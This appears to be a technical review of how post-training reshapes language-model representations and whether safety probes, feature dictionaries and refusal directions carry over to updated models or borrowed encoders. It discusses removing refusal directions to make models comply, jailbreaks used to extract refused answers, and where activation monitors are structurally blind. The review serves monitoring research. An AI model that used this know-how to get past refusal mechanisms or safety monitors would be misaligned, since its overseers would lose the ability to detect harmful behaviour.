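If training reached the optimum for reward with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, correct answers would become more likely on every problem that the starting model sometimes solves. The decline at 256 attempts therefore comes from how training works in practice, not from the objective itself. The decline also concerns only the answers the model writes, and a model that has stopped writing a certain solution may still represent the facts behind it.

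Effective rank cannot show whether reward tuning changes what a model keeps, because it measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, not information about any given property. If an encoder stores a message's subject and urgency as ±1 on two coordinates, its effective rank is 2. If urgency shrinks to ±0.1, the effective rank falls to 1.06, but a linear probe can still recover urgency perfectly. Adding a coordinate of random noise would raise the effective rank without adding any information about the message.

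Two of Li and colleagues' own results on base models support the caution that a fall in effective rank during RLVR does not by itself show that the model has lost knowledge. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from the vectors of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, its accuracy on science questions barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%, so the information the model needed was mostly in directions with less variance. In the Pythia models, most of the improvement in answering factual questions came late in pretraining, while the vectors were becoming more concentrated in a few directions.

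### Preference information

Conklin and colleagues ran models from before and after post-training on 10,000 samples of preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They used their soft-entropy estimator to measure how much information the models' vectors contain about which answer is preferred.

In the Llama family, post-trained models consistently contained more of this preference information than their base models. In the Gemma family, only the most recent generation, Gemma 3, showed a consistent increase. Post-training hardly changed complexity, which is the amount of information the models contain about the input tokens. Conklin and colleagues suggest that pretraining determines the broad compression, and post-training then changes which information the model contains.

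"Edits" may be too strong a word, because if every text has its own vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, the base model's vectors already contain everything the text reveals about the label. The estimator is coarse, so the increase probably means that the vectors for preferred and rejected answers have moved further apart and become easier to distinguish. Across 47 models, those with more preference information also tended to follow precise instructions better. The rank correlation was a modest 0.39, and it does not show that the preference information caused the better performance.

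### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the weights of released models before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The table combines the paper's figures with the changes in effective rank.

| Stage | Effective rank in Tülu 3.1 | Weights unchanged in released models |
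|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises | 6–15% |
| Preference optimisation | Rises | 77–96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Falls | 69–86% |

Preference optimisation affects spread much as SFT does, but like reinforcement learning, it changes few weights. A single measure is therefore not enough to judge how similar two training stages are.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to the training text. A model needs little adjustment when it learns from answers close to those it would already write. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers with the ordinary supervised loss also changed few weights. Penalising departures from the reference model had little effect on how many weights changed. The source of the text may therefore matter more than whether the loss contains a reward.

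Changing only a few weights can still change the vectors substantially. In the four models tested, the changes were spread over nearly all layers, and the matrices of changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could move a vector in almost any direction. The count of changed weights also depends on rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes do not appear in the released files.

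### How a crosscoder attributes features to models

To find out what changes inside the vectors, researchers need to compare the features of two models. Separately trained feature dictionaries are hard to match, even when they describe the same model. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models:

1. Run both models on the same text and save their vectors for each token, h₁ and h₂.
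2. Compute one list of feature activations from the two vectors together, f = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b).
3. Rebuild each model's vector from this shared list with its own matrix of directions, D₁f for the first model and D₂f for the second, plus a constant.
4. Train all the matrices to rebuild both vectors accurately with few active features.

Each feature therefore has a single activation but two directions, d₁ and d₂. If a feature helps to rebuild only the second model's vectors, training should shrink d₁ towards zero. Researchers measure this with the ratio

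‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for a feature found only in the second model.

### Supervised and reinforcement-trained models

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT from a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

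Most features had a ratio near 0.5 in both comparisons. But after SFT, many features had a ratio above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and others remained only in the base model. Very few features fell into either group after reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 40% to about 70%, but accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

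Shi and colleagues then looked for features responsible for the reinforcement-trained models' success outside mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the tuned model got right, and found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the tuned model across all five test sets. Switching these features off made the tuned Qwen3-4B fail more than 40% of the selected questions in two of the sets. Increasing their activity in the base models corrected 12% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model and the test set. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

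The second result is weaker than it looks. The base model had answered all the selected questions incorrectly, so a change that only made it guess at random would correct about a quarter of those with four options, and only the higher figures are clearly better than that.

The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is also not fully controlled, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on solutions from another model. Either difference could explain why SFT produced more new features. Reinforcement learning preserved the base model's features without any penalty for departing from that model, so such a penalty is not necessary to preserve them.

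### Features that only seem new

The crosscoders in this study also had a known weakness. To keep the number of active features low, their training penalized each feature's activation multiplied by the total length of its two directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look as if it belongs only to the tuned model.

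The first problem, complete shrinkage, affects features that the base model uses only weakly. Shrinking the base direction to zero can reduce the penalty more than it increases the error, so the feature appears to be absent from the base model.

The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models. A shared feature with activation f adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features, one for the base model and one for the tuned model, add f + f = 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

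To detect false cases, Minder and colleagues take the direction of a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's vectors. They then divide that multiple by the best multiple for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They apply the test separately to the part of each vector that the crosscoder rebuilds, which reveals decoupling, and to the part it misses, which reveals shrinkage.

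On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as "chat-only", and most of them failed this test. A crosscoder that replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, found chat-only features that were mostly genuine. They included features that respond to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own feelings and to several reasons for refusing. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

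So chat tuning can produce directions that a crosscoder does not find in the base model. But Minder and colleagues note that the method cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. The false-feature problem also makes Shi and colleagues' count for SFT unreliable. Their contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning is more trustworthy because both comparisons used the same penalty, though shrinkage and decoupling may not have affected both equally.

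### On-policy distillation

Yu, Ye and colleagues used the corrected kind of crosscoder in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. The student learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets much more detailed feedback.

Yu and colleagues trained a student model with 1.5 billion parameters under three teachers. Across 3 million tokens of new text, the student neither gained nor lost any feature that was active at least ten times. The activation frequency of 98.2% to 99.6% of its frequently used features changed by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 largely unique features, respectively, and the student acquired none of them.

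The remaining teacher, JustRL, is a reinforcement-trained version of the student, so the two can be compared directly to see what reinforcement learning changed. JustRL had no features of its own, but existing features were active at different rates. A feature for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, was active 34% less often in JustRL than in the original student. After distillation, it was active 35% less often in the student.

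In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues gave a student some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its teacher's answers before distillation. This added no features either, whereas the SFT that Shi and colleagues studied did. The results may differ because the teacher that wrote these answers also guided the later distillation, or because the two studies used different kinds of crosscoder.

The supervised training did change how strongly the student used its features. Yu and colleagues added the same change to the vectors of a student that had skipped this training, without altering its weights. Its average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had received the training. Applying the change to randomly chosen features did not help. Changing only how strongly a model uses its existing features can therefore improve its reasoning.

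A crosscoder can also miss new features. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), explains that BatchTopK can assign only a limited number of active features, and that common shared features reduce the reconstruction error most. It therefore tends to miss a rare feature that matters for only one behaviour. Kassem and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' vectors. In tests on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training to believe a false fact or to conceal a word, the new version found features that controlled the trained behaviour. Existing crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, found none with comparable effects. If a crosscoder finds no new features, this is therefore strong evidence against widespread change but weak evidence against a small change that matters for safety.

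### Refusal depends on the training method

The strongest evidence that tuning does more than adjust what is already there comes from refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a reference model.

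Each resulting model's refusal direction is the average vector for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In all three model families, every method shifted this direction away from the base model's, and the three methods' directions also differed from one another. Ordinary SFT and ORPO gave directions more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching to find which components cause a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect after ordinary SFT was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusals. After SFT with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted them. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. On one set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, the compliance rate was 65.5% for the base model, 34.3% after ordinary SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning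 and 1.2% after ORPO.

The refusal mechanism found in one of these models therefore does not describe the others, even though all three started from the same weights. This counts against the claim that tuning only strengthens or weakens existing mechanisms. It is not evidence that tuning changes which facts the vectors contain, because the base model may already represent that a request is harmful, and each tuning method may connect this information to refusal differently.

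The study is also a limited test of the training objective. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training data only partly matched the data for the other methods. None of the three methods was reinforcement learning. The results were also somewhat unstable. On a second run, the same ORPO-trained Gemma model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

When training stages are applied in sequence, the later ones seem to disturb refusal much less. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, another 2026 paper, examined released OLMo checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused. After SFT, the model had a working refusal direction, which stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages. The two studies are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues applied each method directly to a base model, while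 the later OLMo stages started from a model that already refused.

### Long reinforcement-learning runs

Much of this evidence comes from models that changed little. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, distillation changed the student's vectors by only 7–12% of their length. With one of the teachers, even the student's next-token predictions hardly changed, so we can conclude almost nothing from the absence of new features in that case. Shi and colleagues trained for one pass through their problems, about 370 batches.

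The best evidence on longer training comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of its weights were unchanged, so long training evidently does not have to change most of a model's weights. But this figure does not measure what the vectors hold, and changes to the other 14% of weights could still alter them a great deal.

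The effects of reinforcement learning also seem to accumulate. In Tülu 3.1, effective rank and success with 256 attempts both kept falling during RLVR. Reward alone creates no pressure to maintain distinctions that don't affect the model's best answer, so some of them could fade over a long run even if a short one leaves them intact.

When a model trains briefly on its own answers, the evidence favours the view that training changes how the model uses its existing features rather than what it represents. The evidence for this view is much weaker for supervised training on another model's text, which may create new features, and for reinforcement learning that continues for many thousands of steps. For these long runs, researchers have counted changed weights but have hardly begun to compare features.

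## Do probes and feature dictionaries carry over to a differently trained model?

Companies often replace a language model with a newer one trained from the same base. A developer who monitored the old model then has to decide whether to keep the old probes and feature dictionaries or build new ones, which takes more data and computation. An interpretability tool or finding can carry over in three senses:

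- **The same tool works unchanged.** The developer applies the old urgency probe, with its old weights, to the new model's vectors.
- **The same method works after refitting.** The developer trains a new urgency probe on the new model in the same way and gets similar accuracy.
- **The same conclusion holds.** Something that researchers learned about the old model, such as which features lead it to refuse a request, is also true of the new one.

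Passing one test of transfer does not guarantee passing another. A probe trained on one model can fail on a second model even when a new probe works well there. A reused dictionary can reconstruct the second model's internal vectors accurately even though different features now control a behaviour.

### Reusing a probe on eight later models

The most direct test of an unchanged probe is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to distinguish requests a chat model should refuse from those it should answer. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds of request contain the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and another asks how to kill a person.

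Each probe read one layer of the residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data, then applied it unchanged to two later models built from the same base. One was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was the instruction-tuned chat model released by the base model's developer.

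For each model, Tsatsos also computed a safety direction, which is the average vector for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. The table shows how far this direction turned between the base model and each later model, and how much the reused probe's AUC changed.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled model: rotation | Distilled model: change in AUC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUC |
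|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

Distillation turned the safety direction by 17° to 35°, but the AUC hardly changed, and the size of the rotation did not predict the size of the change in AUC. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

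These results do not rule out some loss of performance when a probe is reused. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the uncertainty interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the later model also did slightly better than the reused one, by 0.006 to 0.033.

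### Why a probe can survive a rotation

A linear probe's score, w·h + b, depends only on how far the vector h extends along w. If further training moves vectors at right angles to w, the score stays the same.

Suppose the average vectors for unsafe and safe prompts in a base model differ by 2 along one coordinate and not at all along another, and that individual vectors have a standard deviation of 1 along each. A probe that uses the first coordinate has an AUC of 0.92. Suppose further training leaves this difference in place and adds a difference of 1.15 along the second coordinate. The direction from the safe average to the unsafe average has turned by 30°, but the old probe still has an AUC of 0.92. A new probe that uses both coordinates could reach 0.95.

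To compare the old and new probes, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations:

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. In the example, the old probe has a separation of 2 and the new one 2.31, so the old probe keeps 87% of what is available. This equals cos 30°. Tsatsos shows that a reused probe keeps exactly cos θ of the separation if the two groups form equal, round clouds and the only source of loss is a rotation by θ.

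For the distilled models, this formula predicts that the probes keep 0.82 to 0.86 of the separation, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. Real vectors do not form round clouds, which could explain the difference. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate in the example were 3 instead of 1, a new probe would gain little from that coordinate, and the old one would keep 0.98 of the separation.

The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from four distilled models. Among the instruction-tuned models, two probes kept more than the formula predicts and two kept less. Tsatsos therefore calls the pattern exploratory.

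### New prompts and reinforcement learning

Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, which were not used to train the probes. This set contained 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. Moving a probe from the base model to a later model changed its AUC by −0.015 to +0.053, so the probes carried over here too.

But the probes were much weaker on these prompts even before the model changed. Their AUC on the base models was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, partly because they respond to alarming wording. Changing the prompts therefore lowered their AUC by 0.09 to 0.24, far more than any change of model did. A developer who checks only whether a probe still works after a model update could miss this larger problem.

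The study does not show whether probes still work after reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried models that other researchers had trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. These models' vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' vectors, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether probes still work after a model changes. The Llama chat model was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the study cannot separate their effects.

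### Truthfulness and refusal

Whether a tool carries over also depends on the property it detects. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish true from false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. On the instruction-tuned version, these probes ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on that version.

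The base model's refusal direction carried over much less well. Du and colleagues tested it by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's vectors or removing it to change what the model writes. The instruction-tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding the model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

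This does not conflict with the results on harmful-request probes, because a base model can represent that a request is harmful without having learned to refuse it.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied information that chat models normally refuse to give. They asked three base models questions such as what the average IQ is in various occupations, and trained probes to predict the answers from the vectors for a neutral sentence about each occupation. They then applied these probes to the instruction-tuned versions, and used jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) to get those models' answers.

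Probes trained on the base models often predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models, but some did much worse, especially for political figures and invented names. These failures are hard to interpret because the base and chat versions of a model may answer the same question differently, so a probe can fail even if tuning has not changed its input vectors.

Probes may also carry over less well from a chat model back to its base. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), harmful-output probes trained on instruction-tuned models had an AUC of only 0.717 on base Mistral and 0.700 on base Llama. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that vectors for factual statements almost always worked when copied from the base model to the tuned model, but often failed in the other direction. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable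 and adds new ones. If so, a chat model's probe may rely on something the base model lacks. They found an exception in refusal directions, which worked only from the tuned model to the base.

### Feature dictionaries from base models

Training a feature dictionary takes much more compute than training a probe, so researchers have a strong reason to reuse one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, gave early evidence that this can work. They replaced one layer's vectors in a chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They scored the result on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the vectors with zeros.

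In the chat version of Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model, according to figures Tsatsos cites. Both percentages look high because the baseline is replacing a layer with zeros, which raises the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Both dictionaries correspond to a loss of about 1.8, and the difference between them is tiny.

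Dictionaries trained on the base model failed on the chat model for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. Even on the other models, the dictionaries could not reconstruct a few exceptionally long activation vectors, mostly at the start of a text. These were less than 1% of the total but caused large errors in later layers. Kissane and colleagues fixed this for Mistral by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary.

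Some companies have since used base-model dictionaries to study post-trained models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, used a dictionary of about 2 million features from the base version of GPT-4o to analyse conversations with its post-trained versions.

### Features that survive but respond to different inputs

A base model's dictionary can rebuild a chat model's vectors even if its features play different roles in the chat model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the share of variation in the vectors that a base dictionary failed to explain, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change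 of text had a larger effect than the change of model, as it did for Tsatsos's probes.

Galichin and colleagues then selected tokens where the two models' vectors differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9). The dictionary still captured much of what was different about the chat model's vectors, but with different features, a change they call feature drift. Of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both.

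Galichin and colleagues found the 64 dictionary features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the Gemma-2-2B base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features from each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed each approximation separately from the chat model's vectors. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

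So the dictionary carried over, but a conclusion from the base model about which features respond to harmful requests did not. This may be partly because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its conversation template and the base model at a line break. The chat model's features also reproduced the refusal direction only roughly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. Some of what the dictionary missed may be new to the chat model, since Minder and colleagues found directions in a chat model that its base model appears to lack.

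An overall score can miss this kind of gap. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), another study of Gemma, compared a base dictionary with one trained further on chat data. The two did about equally well on prediction loss, but the base dictionary's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original (an error of about 31°), compared with 0.98 (about 11°) for the other. A developer who needs a particular direction should therefore test how well the dictionary reconstructs it.

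### Models with no shared starting point

In every case where a probe or feature dictionary worked unchanged on a second model, the two models shared the same base. If two models start from different random weights, nothing makes their coordinates match. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, applied probes from Llama-3.1-8B directly to Mistral-7B, and vice versa. The probes did no better than guessing, even though both models use vectors of 4,096 numbers.

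The probing method carries over. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, separate probes for harmful output reached an AUC of at least 0.97 on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, even though the cosine between any two probes' weights was below 0.02. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about that size.

To reuse the old probe, a developer needs a map between the two models' vectors. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain why a linear map is a reasonable choice. Suppose two models compute their output scores from final vectors h and h′ of the same length with matrices U and U′, and the scores agree on every input:

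U′h′ = Uh

If both matrices have full rank and the vectors span the whole space, U′ has a left inverse, and multiplying by it gives h′ = Mh for an invertible matrix M. The old probe then gives the same output on M⁻¹h′ as it did on h. If the models also add constants to their scores, the map can include a shift, which makes it affine. Real models give the same scores only approximately, if at all, and the result covers only the final layer, so developers have to test such maps in practice.

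Lee and Kondor also point out that if a developer has 11 probes, the map only has to match the directions that affect at least one of their scores. They fitted maps for these directions using ordinary texts that both models had processed, without any labels from the new model. The table shows how probes from Qwen2.5-7B performed after this step.

| Property | AUC on Qwen2.5-7B | AUC on Qwen2.5-14B | AUC on Mistral-7B |
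|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Need for moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 |

The sentiment probe worked almost as well on Mistral, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its usefulness. So one successful transfer is weak evidence that the same map will work for another property.

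### Maps for dictionaries and steering

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between small and large models of the same family, such as Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained one map in each direction and penalised the pair if mapping a vector to the other model and back changed it. Because the maps and the main steps of a dictionary are linear, they could convert a small model's dictionary directly into one for the larger model.

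The converted dictionaries were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. This is partly unavoidable, since a dictionary from a model with shorter vectors can describe only part of the longer vectors' space. But they were a good starting point for further training, which in one pair of models took 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch. Chen and colleagues also transferred directions that make a model answer in another language. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

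Other studies have moved steering directions between models with simple maps. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used affine maps from small models to larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map only to the vectors that models use to score output tokens, and in most cases the transferred directions had similar effects to the originals. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) moved directions from Gemma to Llama. The best rotation worked better than an unrestricted linear map and kept much of the effect of Llama's own directions.

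### Comparing inputs with shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe every new input by the angles between its vector and the anchors' vectors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

where h(x) joins the vectors from all layers and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. This list has one number per anchor, whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model's lists also fits another's. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves the angles unchanged. The method should therefore work if two models arrange inputs at similar angles, as the convergence view predicts.

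Probes often carry over to a differently trained model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to detect unsafe answers and tested them on models left out of training. The average AUC was 0.864 on one set of prompts and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchor-based probes trained and tested on the same model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the transferred probes kept an average of 85% of the same-model probes' improvement over that. The losses were larger when they allowed false alarms on only 10% of negative cases, which is closer to how a monitor operates.

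Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They scored 0.52 on it, compared with an average of 0.78 on held-out models in the original group. A new probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.79, so the information was present and linearly readable, but the old probe could not use it, even when activations were expressed as angles. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some parts of the network, which may contribute to the failure, but the study could not separate this from other differences between the models.

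These results support partial convergence among chat models, including models from different companies. They do not show that models trained on different objectives converge, because all these models were first trained on next-token prediction.

### From next-token prediction to contrastive tuning

The clearest test of a change in objective would be to tune a copy of a next-token model contrastively and apply the original's probes and dictionaries to the copy. Suitable pairs of models exist. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which describes a Persian search model, lists several text encoders made from next-token models, including the Qwen3 Embedding family. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian language models whose developers converted smaller versions into encoders by contrastive training of all the weights. But a limited literature search found no study that tested whether probes or dictionaries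 carry over within such a pair.

The results for chat models may not apply to contrastively tuned models. Chat tuning still trains a model to write text, while contrastive tuning rewards only vectors that distinguish matching texts from others. In Badger's experiments, a new decoder could not recover most of the text from an autoencoder's vectors after contrastive training. Some developers also change the network during conversion so that each position can attend to later text as well as earlier text. The Neurograf encoders average the final vectors over all tokens, so a probe trained on the last token's vector would receive a different kind of input.

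A useful experiment would record activations from both models at the same layer and token positions, then compare the old probe, the old probe after a linear map, and a newly trained probe.

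## What this means for monitors that use a borrowed encoder

Companies often have to choose a monitor before anyone has run an experiment like this. To save time or computation, they may build it on a borrowed encoder that was trained for another purpose, or on tools made for an earlier model. The table shows three examples.

| Arrangement | What the monitor reads | Mismatch in objective |
|---|---|---|
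| Inherited probe | The current model's vectors, with a probe from an earlier version | Later training on chosen answers or rewards may have moved the vectors |
| Separate encoder | A contrastive text or image encoder's vectors, with a classifier on top | The matched pairs may not have rewarded the encoder for recording the property |
| Base-model dictionary | The current model's vectors, described with features learned from its base model | The base model learned only next-token prediction, so the dictionary may lack directions that later tuning added |

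The inherited probe usually has the smallest mismatch because the current model started from the old model's weights. Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts almost as well after distillation or chat tuning, but that study did not test long runs of reinforcement learning.

A separate encoder can have a much larger mismatch between what it was trained to distinguish and what the monitor needs to distinguish. For example, a search company might train a text encoder to match questions with passages that answer them. A request to write a piece of malware and a request to explain how the same malware works may match the same passages. Training then does little to make the encoder separate the two requests, although the monitor has to tell them apart.

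A base-model dictionary has a second mismatch, because it is itself trained to rebuild vectors from only a few features. If a feature adds a direction of length 1 to one vector in 10,000, leaving it out raises the average squared error by only 0.0001. The dictionary can therefore miss a rare property even if the base model represents it clearly.

### Inputs that share a vector

A classifier gives the same score to any two inputs with the same vector. Let a(z) be the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at vector z, and let S be the set of vectors that harmful and harmless inputs share. To avoid flagging any harmless input in S, the monitor needs a(z) = 0 throughout S. It then misses every harmful input there, so

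share of harmful inputs caught ≤ 1 − P(Z in S | harmful)

If the encoder gives 20% of harmful inputs the same vector as a harmless input, no classifier that sees only the vectors can catch more than 80% of harmful inputs without also flagging some of those harmless ones. A more complex classifier or more labelled data does not change this limit.

The number of false alarms needed to catch more than 80% of harmful conversations depends on how many harmless conversations share vectors with harmful ones. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and 200 of these share their vectors with 0.5% of the harmless conversations. An otherwise perfect monitor can catch 800 harmful conversations with no false alarms. To catch all 1,000, it must also flag 4,995 harmless ones. Its AUC is still 0.9995 because nearly every harmful conversation scores higher than nearly every harmless one,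 so this limit can be almost invisible in the AUC.

Nikolaou and colleagues' results suggest that a language model rarely gives two different prompts exactly the same representation when it reads both in full. Steps before or after the encoder can still make different inputs identical. If an encoder reads only the first 512 tokens, two documents that first differ at token 600 get the same vector. Image encoders often shrink photographs, which can erase small print. Rounding stored vectors can make close ones identical. A security tester and a criminal may also send exactly the same request, and a monitor that reads only the request can't tell them apart.

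Vectors that nearly coincide cause similar trouble for a weak reader. For a linear probe with weights w, the scores of two vectors before squashing differ by at most

|w·h − w·h′| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h − h′‖

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. If the penalty on large weights keeps ‖w‖ at 5, their scores can differ by at most 1.6, so the probe can at best give one input a probability of 69% and the other 31%. Even this requires w to point exactly along the difference between the two vectors, which may vary in direction from pair to pair.

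### Image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, the benchmark on which CLIP did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures with similar vectors in CLIP but different vectors in DINOv2, the vision model that learns without captions. They inspected each "CLIP-blind" pair, wrote questions about the visible difference and put them to models that take both images and text. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures. All the models tested struggled, including GPT-4V, then a leading model. Most open models of this kind used CLIP as their image encoder at the time.

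A related version of the benchmark tests image encoders directly. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes it as covering nine kinds of visual difference, including orientation, quantity, and state or condition, with 15 pairs for each. For a factory monitor, a difference in state could be whether a machine's guard is open or closed.

Later work has improved these scores, but often only slightly. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), one CLIP model got 17 of the 135 pairs right (12.59%). Further training to align its vectors with DINOv2's raised this to 21 pairs (15.56%). Two other CLIP models gained four and three pairs (2.96 and 2.22 percentage points). *un²CLIP* also improved on the original CLIP models by fine-tuning them to capture more visual detail.

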